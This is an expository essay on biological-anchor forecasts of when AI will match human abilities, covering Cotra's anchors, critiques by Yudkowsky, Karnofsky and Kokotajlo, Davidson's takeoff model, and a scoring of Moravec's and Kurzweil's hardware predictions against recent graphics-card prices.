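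Estimates of how much computation simulating the environment would add to the evolution anchor differ enormously. Jennifer Lin argued that repeating evolution would need a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs and simulated bodies to connect the two, but she didn't estimate how much computation this would take. Nuño Sempere estimated that the environment would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or possibly more. Even the higher figure is less than a hundred-billionth of the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP, so adding it wouldn't meaningfully change the total. The blogger meanderingmoose estimated that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

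The right correction depends on how much detail the simulation needs, which nobody knows. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to improve on Sempere's estimate and gave up. They also saw that simulating a smaller world with fewer animals would take less computation, but its designers would have to guess what is enough to produce intelligence. That would weaken the anchor's appeal, which is that it relies on what actually happened.

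They had more success with Erdil's energy-based estimate of 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which converts energy to computation at the Landauer limit, an efficiency living things don't approach. Using the efficiency of the human brain instead gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and using that of the whole body gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both are close to Cotra's figure, but this is weak confirmation because the conversion, like Cotra's calculation, relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power.

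Another objection is that Earth's history may have been unusually lucky, since people can exist only on a planet where intelligence evolved. A typical repeat of evolution might need many more attempts, which Erdil thought could raise the computation required by up to six orders of magnitude.

Evolution was also a wasteful way to design brains. Population sizes depended on food and space, not on how many animals a good search needed, and many animals died for reasons unrelated to their brains. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought evolution so inefficient that he would lower the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

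None of these changes moves the median date much, because the evolution anchor has little weight and requires far more compute than Cotra expected anyone to be able to afford by 2050. The anchor matters for the late end of the forecast. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* finds that, with this anchor alone, Cotra's model doesn't reach a 50% chance until about 2090 and stays near 50% after that. The probability levels off because she limited how far computing prices could fall and algorithms could improve. Once both reach their limits, only economic growth increases the affordable compute.

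### Does Moore's law do the work?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate anchors obscure a simple assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually afford any requirement, even one based on the whole of evolution.

In the simplified forecast for the medium-horizon anchor, spending rises about 500,000-fold between AlphaStar's $1 million training run and 2050, while the price of computation falls about 4,000-fold and algorithms improve 1,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for nearly half of the combined growth and cheaper computing for less than a third.

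Nostalgebraist was right that the forecast fails without continued hardware progress, though hardware progress alone isn't enough to produce its date. At 2020 prices, the 2050 budget of about $510 billion would buy 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 600 times too little for the medium-horizon anchor even after algorithms reached their limit. If spending then grew only with the economy, at 3% a year, closing that gap would take more than two centuries.

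A better version of this criticism is that the date depends more on the trends than on the biology. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* tested this by keeping Cotra's anchors and weights but using superforecasters' median predictions for prices, spending and algorithms. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Among other differences, the superforecasters expected computing prices to halve every 4.1 years instead of 2.5, and the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2025 instead of $1 billion.

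*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most of her time on the training requirement, whose distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the trends. She said that, of the model's four main parts, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her figure came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. She assumed slower progress than they had measured, because researchers can improve directly on a fixed image test but not on a transformative task that no system can yet do.

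### Single values for uncertain trends

Hobbhahn criticized the model as too confident. It used a wide distribution for the training requirement but single values for how quickly computing prices would fall and how quickly algorithms would improve. He thought both rates should also have been distributions, and that they should have been allowed to change over time.

Going from AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to the anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP requires an increase of 11.5 orders of magnitude. This takes 16 years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and 29 years if it grows 2.5-fold. A model that fixes the growth rate at one value gives a narrow range of dates for this anchor, even if its author thinks the two rates equally likely. Accounting for uncertainty about the rate raises the forecast probability of both very early and very late dates.

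Cotra published separate conservative and aggressive forecasts, along with a spreadsheet in which readers could change the inputs, so people could see how the date responds to different assumptions. But the headline probabilities, which are the numbers people quote, don't include this uncertainty. When she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her estimates were very much in flux and that many inputs weren't well pinned down.

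Karnofsky defended a looser use of the model in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The lifetime and evolution anchors are more believable as rough limits than as point estimates, and they are informative even to a reader who doesn't trust the date of 2050. But limits on the computation required put limits on the date only if the trends hold. Using the superforecasters' inputs shifted the date by 40 years without any change to the anchors.

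The model also assumes that a developer who can afford the computation can probably train the system. Karnofsky points out that the system needs huge numbers of attempts at the right tasks, and arranging these may be harder than buying chips. The Internet provides examples for predicting text, but no comparable supply exists for running a laboratory or a company.

### What Davidson's model and GATE added

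Cotra's model treats transformative AI as arriving all at once, when a large enough training run becomes affordable. AI is likely to become useful well before that, and useful AI can bring in money and help with research. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the Full Takeoff Model, which includes these effects. His *Takeoff speeds report* keeps a training requirement in effective FLOP, but replaces the single threshold with the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, weighted by how much people earned from each task in 2020.

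Davidson's main measure is the time from AI that could automate 20% of tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He counts AI as able to automate a task only if organisations could put it to work profitably within about a year. He chose 20% somewhat arbitrarily. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he explains that a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, while AI that could automate 50% might already have transformative effects.

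Davidson's "effective FLOP gap" is the increase in effective compute needed to get from 20% to 100% automation. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI takes four years to cross it. If AI helps researchers enough to raise the growth to thirtyfold a year, it takes 2.7 years. AI helps more as automation increases, so the later part of the gap is quicker to cross than the earlier part. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

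Davidson also estimated the cost of running AI from the brain's computing power. He noted that an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, rented for about $1 an hour and delivered roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten could match a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s brain for $10 an hour. He concluded that once AI could do a task, it would usually be cheaper than a person.

The number of chips can still limit automation, because replacing everyone who does a task takes enough hardware to match their combined output. But hardware that can train a human-level system can also run many copies of it. A training run of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, the medium-horizon requirement after a thousandfold improvement in algorithms, requires 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s to finish in 120 days. At Cotra's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy, the same hardware could run 290 million copies.

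GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, also links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can automate. It requires an estimate of the compute at which AI can do every task, and biological anchors are one way to choose that estimate. Its main addition is a model of the whole economy, in which investors decide how much to spend on chips and AI research based on the returns they expect. Cotra instead fixed the growth of spending in advance. In GATE, automation increases output, and some of that output pays for more computing. If the training requirement is lower, developers therefore reach it sooner, both because they need less compute and because AI starts earning money to pay for compute earlier.

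## Judging whether equal computation means equal ability

A brain estimate on a chart gives the computing power that would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Concluding that a computer at the same height has the brain's abilities requires three further premises. Computation must be the scarce input, so that developers who have enough of it don't spend decades waiting for something else. Suitable software must follow soon after the hardware. And that software must use computation about as well as a brain does. If the brain estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a program needs a thousand times as many operations as a brain for the same work, a machine needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to work at the same speed.

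The Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, but nobody then knew how to write a program that would let it hold a conversation or tidy a room. Critics and defenders of these charts disagree about whether such gaps mean that software lags behind hardware or that the whole method is flawed.

### Does software require a theory of the brain?

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's forecast in MIT Technology Review. Kurzweil expected a "singularity", in which machines surpass all human abilities, by 2045. Allen and Greaves replied that this required software as well as hardware, and that nobody could create the software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of such arguments).

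They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them contrasting a computer, which has billions of identical transistors, with the brain, in which evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job.

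AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen's argument into steps. Developers could get the software by understanding the brain, copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts notes that he described the rates of progress only in words. Knowing that progress is slow and much work remains doesn't settle whether researchers will finish by a given year. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and hadn't answered the arguments in his book.

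Developers have since made much progress towards building such software from scratch, without the understanding that Allen and Greaves thought essential. Engineers chose GPT-3's network design and its task, predicting the next token, without writing down the rules it follows to produce a grammatical sentence. Training then adjusted its 175 billion parameters until the predictions were good.

A weaker form of the objection still holds. Extra computing power may do little for developers until they have the knowledge to use it. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives an example from the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. Training one larger model, as a present-day developer might suggest, wasn't a good alternative because wider neural networks helped little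 at the time and deeper ones didn't work. So in 2007, a year before Roadrunner, software limited AI as much as hardware did.

### Moravec's evidence that performance follows hardware

Moravec thought better software would follow once researchers had faster machines. He based this partly on three decades of computer vision. A computer of 1 MIPS could track a white line, 10 MIPS was enough to track a complicated grey patch, as cruise missiles did, and 100 MIPS was enough to track a road.

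The kind of software changed too. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from programs carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh many possibilities using many adjustable settings, and learning procedures set these better than programmers did. Programs that read printed text changed this way as computers went from 10 to 100 MIPS. Early ones relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while later ones learned whole typefaces from examples. This partly answers Allen and Greaves, because it suggests that faster machines reduce the understanding a programmer has to supply.

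Chess comes close to a controlled comparison. Most AI programs had only about 1 MIPS of computing power until 1990, but computer companies gave chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs rose from a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997, while the rest of the field made little progress. Moravec credits a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

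Differences other than computing power complicate the comparison. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so it rewards searching through possible moves far more than translation or housework would. Most AI laboratories also lost funding in the 1970s, which may have slowed them regardless of processor speed. And when performance rises with hardware, we can't tell from that record alone how much of the gain came from faster machines and how much from ideas researchers had in the same years.

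Carl Shulman, who studies AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on hardware in a comment on Yudkowsky's article. He treated progress as the product of computation, human research effort and time. Computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few, so he thought computation accounted for more of the change. More computation also lets researchers run more experiments. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also find that computing trends have predictive value, although they think every forecasting method has serious limits. Language models largely drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

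Shulman's argument is good evidence that more computation will bring more ability, but it gives no reason to think that AI will reach the human level just when machines match the estimate of the brain's computation. That would follow only if machines and brains used computation about equally well, which is the premise Yudkowsky mainly disputes.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the 20-watt brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote his article as a dialogue between himself and imagined versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argues that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. With C for available computing, K for knowledge and R for the requirement, AGI becomes possible in the first year t when

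C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Forecasters can plot C, but they have no good way to measure K and know almost nothing about R. An estimate of the brain's computation doesn't fill the gap, because it describes what evolution's design uses rather than what human designers would need at a given level of knowledge.

Yudkowsky uses the brain's power consumption to show what is wrong with comparing resources. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, already drew about 150 kilowatts in the 1940s, as much as 7,500 brains. The comparison looks absurd because people know how differently cells and transistors use energy. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who knew how brains and future AI systems use computation would find differences just as large. Not knowing those details is no reason to expect both to need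 the same amount of computation.

Biologists would agree that brains differ from artificial neural networks. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

Some of the differences favour machines. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can perform no more than about 100 sequential steps in a moment of perception, while a chip can perform billions. A fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the slow ones can't always match the fast one, because some steps depend on the results of others. Yudkowsky concludes that a skilled designer could certainly build a human-level mind with fewer operations per second than a brain usefully performs. Current AI systems get only part of this benefit, because their chips, like brains, get most of their speed from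 doing many operations at once.

Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress against the past. She assumed that better algorithms halve the required computation every two to three years, which implies that methods improved only about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021. Someone with 2006 methods and 50 times as much computing power should then have been able to reproduce the AI of 2021, which he found implausible. Her assumption also implies that a language model built without the transformer should have matched GPT-2 with about twice the computation. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support his objection, since their transformers had much more than a twofold advantage over the older kind of network.

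So the computation needed for a given ability can fall in large jumps that nobody could have predicted from a trend line. Yudkowsky mentioned mixture-of-experts, in which a network uses only some of its parts for each input, as an example of a technique that might cause such a jump. He didn't expect it to succeed, but it became common, in models such as Kimi K2.5. An estimate that assumes a network uses all its parameters for every input doesn't apply to these models.

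The objection is weaker if it means that equal computation predicts nothing about ability. Computation is a better guide than electrical power, because giving developers more computation has repeatedly improved AI, while giving an old program more electricity doesn't make it better. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had appeared by 2026, and improvements in method could still be measured as multiples of computation.

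Karnofsky made a similar point in a reply to Yudkowsky in December 2021. He said he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI had kept improving as its power use rose, had begun to see and recognize speech just as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, and had reached insect-like ability at roughly insect-like power, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought computation met these conditions. The insect condition is the weakest, since machines with far more computing power than a bee still can't do everything a bee does.

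### Can the anchors serve as bounds?

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim Cotra didn't make. Her anchors give a soft upper limit on the computation required, and they don't depend on developers actually training a brain-sized network with 2020 methods. If a crude method would work and developers can afford it in a given year, someone will probably have built the system by then, using that method or a cheaper one. New methods would bring the date forward, so Yudkowsky's expectation of better methods is consistent with this reading.

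Yudkowsky had anticipated the defence in his dialogue. He argued that a method sets an upper limit only if it works, and he doubted that this one would. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size Cotra had calculated and trained in the usual way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. The imagined Open Philanthropy objected that if the crude method might not work, AGI might need more computation than Cotra estimated, so Yudkowsky could not be sure that her date was too late. Yudkowsky granted that the objection was partly fair, but he thought the biological calculation provided very little evidence about the date, and he had other reasons to expect AGI sooner.

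Nobody has run the experiment he described. Language models have improved far beyond GPT-3, but their developers also changed the training, for instance by adding reinforcement learning. Karnofsky had made a looser claim, that something not too far from the GPT design, with decades of further innovation, was a strong contender for reaching human-level AI. Progress since 2021 fits that claim better than the idea that progress would halt early, though it doesn't yet prove that the method will get there.

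Even if the brain estimate is a sound upper limit on the computation needed for human ability, it isn't a minimum, so machines might reach human ability long before they reach the brain's line on a chart. Karnofsky acknowledged a related limit when he told readers who expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology that the anchors gave them no positive reason to change their minds.

### Birds and aeroplanes

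Allen and Greaves also used birds to explain why copying a brain would be hard. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because that also requires knowing how the parts work together. They were right about simulation, but engineers built aeroplanes without simulating birds, and they still don't have a full theory of flapping wings.

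In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws an argument from the history of flight. He imagines a sceptic of the late 1800s who lists everything that birds do and machines can't, such as flapping, soaring for hours and regrowing feathers. The list would have been accurate but no help in predicting when people would fly. Kokotajlo thought the important quantity was an engine's power relative to its weight. He and an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, plotted historical engines and found that this ratio rose over time and reached that of bird muscle at about the time of the first powered flights. On this view, a key resource can determine when a machine matches an animal's ability, even if the two work quite differently.

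Kokotajlo explains why the brain's complexity is poor evidence that AI will be difficult to build. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times as long would make an animal much more likely to die before adulthood. Natural selection would therefore have favoured a small brain packed with instincts and clever shortcuts, even if a larger and simpler one would have worked. People would find a complicated brain whether AI was easy or hard to build, so finding one isn't evidence for either possibility.

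*brains planes blimps and algorithms* recounts that the Wright brothers didn't just wait for a good engine, but studied birds, developed simple models of lift and tested their designs in wind tunnels. Kokotajlo replies that insight determined who flew first, but that the decade in which it happened depended on engines. He argues that even a clumsy design would have flown with engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one history when people would have flown with better engines and worse ideas.

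The analogy is also weaker on the AI side because no theory connects operations per second with intelligence. An engineer can calculate the power an aircraft needs in level flight by multiplying its speed by its drag, which can be measured in a wind tunnel, but the choice of computation as the key resource for AI rests on experience alone. The engine data are also flawed, because Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines and had to use the weight of the whole locomotive for most steam engines. Kokotajlo calls the case weak evidence and would like to see how often inventors succeeded at about the time they matched nature on some key quantity. The case would be much stronger evidence if flight turned out to be typical.

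His argument gives a useful test for objections based on differences between brains and machines. The objector has to show that AI needs the missing property, and that developers won't find a way to get it soon after they have enough computing power. Learning from little data might meet both conditions.

### How much a child and a language model learn from

A generous upper limit shows how few words a child needs. Suppose someone speaks to a child for 12 hours every day, without a pause, at three words a second. By age ten the child has heard

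3 × 43,200 × 3,650 ≈ 470 million words.

GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 225 billion words, if a token is three-quarters of a word. That is about 480 times the child's total. If people speak around the child for only a tenth of that time, which seems more realistic, the ratio is about 4,800. Later models were trained on far more text. Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, which raises the two ratios to about 24,000 and 240,000.

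GPT-3 and a ten-year-old also happen to provide a direct test of whether equal computation brings equal ability. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs

10¹⁵ × 3.2 × 10⁸ s = 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

in ten years. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3 took

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

GPT-3 and a ten-year-old child have the same computation totals but different abilities. GPT-3 could write passable paragraphs about contract law in several languages, which few ten-year-olds can do. It also made mistakes in sums that a ten-year-old can do on paper, and it could not tie a shoelace. It used about 10¹² FLOP for each token. The child's brain performed at least 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for each word it heard, though much of that was used for seeing and moving. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI and brains use computation differently, at least for this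 pair of learners.

The gap in words overstates how much better children are at learning. A child also takes in a great deal of information through the senses. By Moravec's figures, each retina sends the brain a million signals ten times a second, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ in ten years of 12-hour days. That is 5,000 times as many signals as GPT-3 had tokens. Sight can't fully explain the gap, though, because children who are born blind also learn to speak from a modest number of words. Evolution may have prepared the brain for language. The model also learned far more facts than the child did, so some of its extra reading taught it things the child never learned.

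Whether the gap delays human-level AI depends on the task. Developers could make up for inefficient learning with the huge amount of text on the Internet, but many jobs have no comparable source of data. Kokotajlo sketched the strongest objection he could along these lines. By the time a slow learner had gathered enough experience of such a job, the world would have changed or the learner's mistakes would have done too much damage. Larger networks do need less data to learn, but the improvement is too small for them to catch up with people soon. He didn't accept the argument, partly because he hadn't checked its claims. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes must first match the energy efficiency of birds.

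By 2026 some models could learn new tasks quickly after training. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a player has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It described each game to itself as a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan. A model that needed thousands of childhoods' worth of text can therefore learn some new things from less experience than a person needs, which weakens the objection for tasks of this kind.

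Many jobs, however, don't give immediate feedback on every action as the games do. R&D World describes AI agents that each had six days and $3,000 to carry out research. They competently reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject". This doesn't prove that slow learning caused the failures, but Kokotajlo's hypothetical objector would expect trouble in this sort of work.

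### Theorems and household chores

Current AI systems have very uneven abilities by human standards. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems.

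In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

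That score depends partly on how the model controls the robot. In its own tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained to move the body. Language models also learn mainly from text and images, so they have had much less practice at moving than at mathematics. The 61% measures one combination of model, robot and tools, and the newest models are improving quickly.

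Moravec expected computers to master mathematics before movement. He imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers were a rising flood that had already covered the lowlands. The abilities on the peaks mattered for survival, so evolution had a very long time to give the brain good machinery for them. People do mathematics with that same machinery, which didn't evolve for it.

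This explains why one point on a vertical axis can't describe such a profile. Suppose a person can apply a share bᵢ of the brain's computing power B to task i, and a machine can apply a share mᵢ of its own power M. They do equally well when M × mᵢ = B × bᵢ, or

M = B × bᵢ ÷ mᵢ.

M differs from task to task, so each task needs its own horizontal line. In Moravec's figures, for example, the line for arithmetic is fourteen orders of magnitude below the whole brain, while the line for chess is only one and a half orders below it.

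Theorem proving has no single line either. In 1996 EQP, a program at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in algebra by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, which comes to

50 × 10⁶ × 3.0 × 10⁶ s ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions.

At Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second, a human brain does that much computation in 1.5 seconds. The problem happened to suit a search through huge numbers of small logical steps, which people do badly. Most research mathematics didn't suit EQP, and computers needed another thirty years and far more computation to make progress on it.

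Nobody knows where the line for household work is. The peak speed of leading AI chips has passed one estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but a model that generates one robot's instructions token by token may use only a small part of that speed. Its failures could come from too little computation, unsuitable software or too little practice, and the score doesn't show which. The lines also move, because mᵢ rises whenever someone writes better software.

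A chart with one line for the human brain doesn't specify which human abilities the line represents. It could stand for the hardest human task, the average task, or enough tasks to replace most workers, and this choice can matter more than the estimate of the brain's computing power. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

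## Scoring past forecasts

A date read from a chart of brains and computers depends on three claims, each of which can be right while the others are wrong. The hardware claim is about when a machine of a certain speed and price will exist. The requirement claim is about how much computation is enough to do what people do, stated as either an estimate of the brain's computation or a total for training. The ability claim is about when machines will actually do what people do.

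Hardware forecasts are the easiest to score, because computers have published speeds and prices. A forecast that machines will have some ability by a given year can't be scored until that year, and it needs a definition of the ability that people can check. Estimates of how much computing power the ability requires are the hardest to score. If a machine has enough power by the estimate but can't do the work, it may only lack software, so its failure is weak evidence against the estimate. But if a machine does the work with far less power, the estimate was too high, at least for that work.

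Moravec's early predictions show why hardware forecasts and brain estimates should be scored separately. By his own account, he thought at the end of the 1970s that a supercomputer could reach 10¹² operations per second in about 20 years, given the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In 1998 the largest supercomputers did a few million MIPS, or a few times 10¹² operations per second, so his hardware forecast was about right. But by then he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the machines he had predicted were far too slow to match it.

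### The record so far

Secondhand lists of these forecasts often report a date predicted for hardware as a date predicted for AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that in 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. In his own account of his 1988 book, Moravec mentions only a forecast of computing power, that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030.

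AI Futures Project also gives the dates below for Kurzweil in 1999 and for Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Cotra's 2022 date comes from Astral Codex Ten.

| Forecast | Hardware claim | Result by late 2026 | Ability claim | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations/s for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Right; one $699 card passed 10¹³ in 2017 | Human level by 2010 (supercomputers), 2030 (personal computers) | Wrong for 2010; 2030 still open |
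| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations/s and 10⁸ megabytes for about $1,000 in the 2020s | Speed roughly right; memory far short | All human abilities by about 2048 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | See 2005 | — | Human level by 2029 | Open |
| Legg, 2001 | None listed | — | 50% chance of human level by 2028 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations/s for $1,000 in 2023 | Wrong, by a factor of about 100 | 2029, as before | Open |
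| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion training run in 2025 | About right | Transformative AI, median about 2050 | Open; most forecasters now expect it sooner |
| Cotra, 2022 | None listed | — | Median 2040 | Open |

The card in the first row is NVIDIA's GTX 1080 Ti, which peaks at about 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The comparison for Cotra's spending forecast is GPT-6 Astra, which cost roughly $0.5 billion to $1 billion to train at rental prices.

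The only ability claim in the table whose date has passed is the one for 2010, and it was wrong. It is too early to give the rest a final score.

### Does $1,000 buy Moravec's computing speed?

Moravec thought in 1998 that humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He expected 100 million MIPS to reach home computers before 2030. This speed equals 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if one 16-bit FLOP counts as one instruction.

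The test depends on graphics cards, whose prices have risen steeply. PC Gamer's *The latest graphics cards are all increasing in price* (2026) gives the best prices for NVIDIA's RTX 5080 in November 2025 and January 2026, and TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026) has October's prices. The AMD RX 9070 XT price comes from HotHardware's *Best GPU Options To Buy As NVIDIA RTX 50 Prices Surge 41%* (2026), and the RTX 5070 Ti price from *На фоне исчезновения RTX 5090 и RTX 5080 из официального маркетплейса Nvidia* (2026). The speeds are the manufacturers' peak 16-bit figures, without the doubling they advertise for networks in which many weights are zero.

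| Card | US price | Peak (FLOP/s) | FLOP/s per $1,000 | Share of 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | $990, November 2025 | 1.13 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 114% |
| RTX 5080 | $1,268, January 2026 | 1.13 × 10¹⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹³ | 89% |
| RTX 5080 | $2,200, October 2026 | 1.13 × 10¹⁴ | 5.1 × 10¹³ | 51% |
| RTX 5090 | $9,400, October 2026 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 22% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $1,340, November 2026 | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 66% |
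| RX 9070 XT | $730, August 2026 | 1.95 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 267% |

The RTX 5080 passed the test in November 2025 and failed it two months later. A crossing can reverse when prices rise, which a smooth trend line doesn't show. The AMD card still passed easily in August. TechRadar reports that the card's US price rose another 10% in October, which would probably still leave it under $1,000.

Moravec was pricing whole computers, and the remaining $270 isn't enough to buy the other parts. But US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so his $1,000 is worth about $2,000 today, which is a more reasonable budget for a computer with this card. Peak speed also overstates the speed the AMD card can sustain. At 40% of its peak, the card sustains 7.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a little below the target.

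The strictest test would count only general-purpose instructions. A desktop processor with 16 cores, running at 5 GHz and completing four instructions per tick, does

16 × 5 × 10⁹ × 4 = 3.2 × 10¹¹ instructions per second,

about 300 times too few. This seems too strict, since neural networks spend most of their time on the multiplications that graphics cards do well. On the looser count, Moravec's speed forecast was good. Going from 500 MIPS, which he gave as typical for AI programs in 1998, to 100 million MIPS in late 2025 works out to a doubling about every 18 months.

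### Does it buy the memory?

Moravec predicted in his abstract that cheap machines would have the required speed and memory in the 2020s. He put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or 100,000 gigabytes. The RX 9070 XT has 16 gigabytes, 1/6,250 of that amount. To close the gap by the end of 2029, memory would have to double more than twelve times in about three years.

Prices for another card give a rough idea of what the memory would cost. NVIDIA sells the RTX 5060 Ti with either 8 or 16 gigabytes. According to PCGamesN's *Nvidia RTX 50 graphics cards see drastic rises above retail price* (2026), the median US price of the smaller version rose from $470 to $530 between June and August 2026, while the larger one went from $570 to $805. The extra eight gigabytes therefore cost $275 in August, or about $34 each. At that price Moravec's memory would cost

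100,000 × $34 = $3.4 million.

In June it would have cost $1.25 million. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper than graphics memory, but even at a tenth of the August price the total would be $340,000.

Hard disks can store 100,000 gigabytes far more cheaply, but they are too slow to meet Moravec's condition. His ratio of one megabyte per MIPS means that a computer can run through its whole memory in about a second. Five disks of 20,000 gigabytes, each reading 250 megabytes a second, would take 22 hours to read in full.

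The hardware forecast was therefore wrong about memory by more than three orders of magnitude. This shortfall matters less if human-level AI needs less memory than the forecast assumed. That may be the case, since Kimi K2.5 does a wide range of language and coding tasks with about a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

### Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶

Kurzweil's hardware prediction for 2023 was much too high. That year the RTX 4090, which launched at $1,599, gave about 1.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per $1,000 at 16 bits. The 10¹⁶ he had predicted was 97 times higher, and his other brain estimate, 2 × 10¹⁶, was 194 times higher.

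The AMD card at its August 2026 price is still 75 times too slow for 2 × 10¹⁶, and the RTX 5090 at its October price is about 900 times too slow. If price-performance improved by 49% a year from the AMD card's level, the wait would be

ln 75 ÷ ln 1.49 ≈ 10.8 years,

which ends in 2037.

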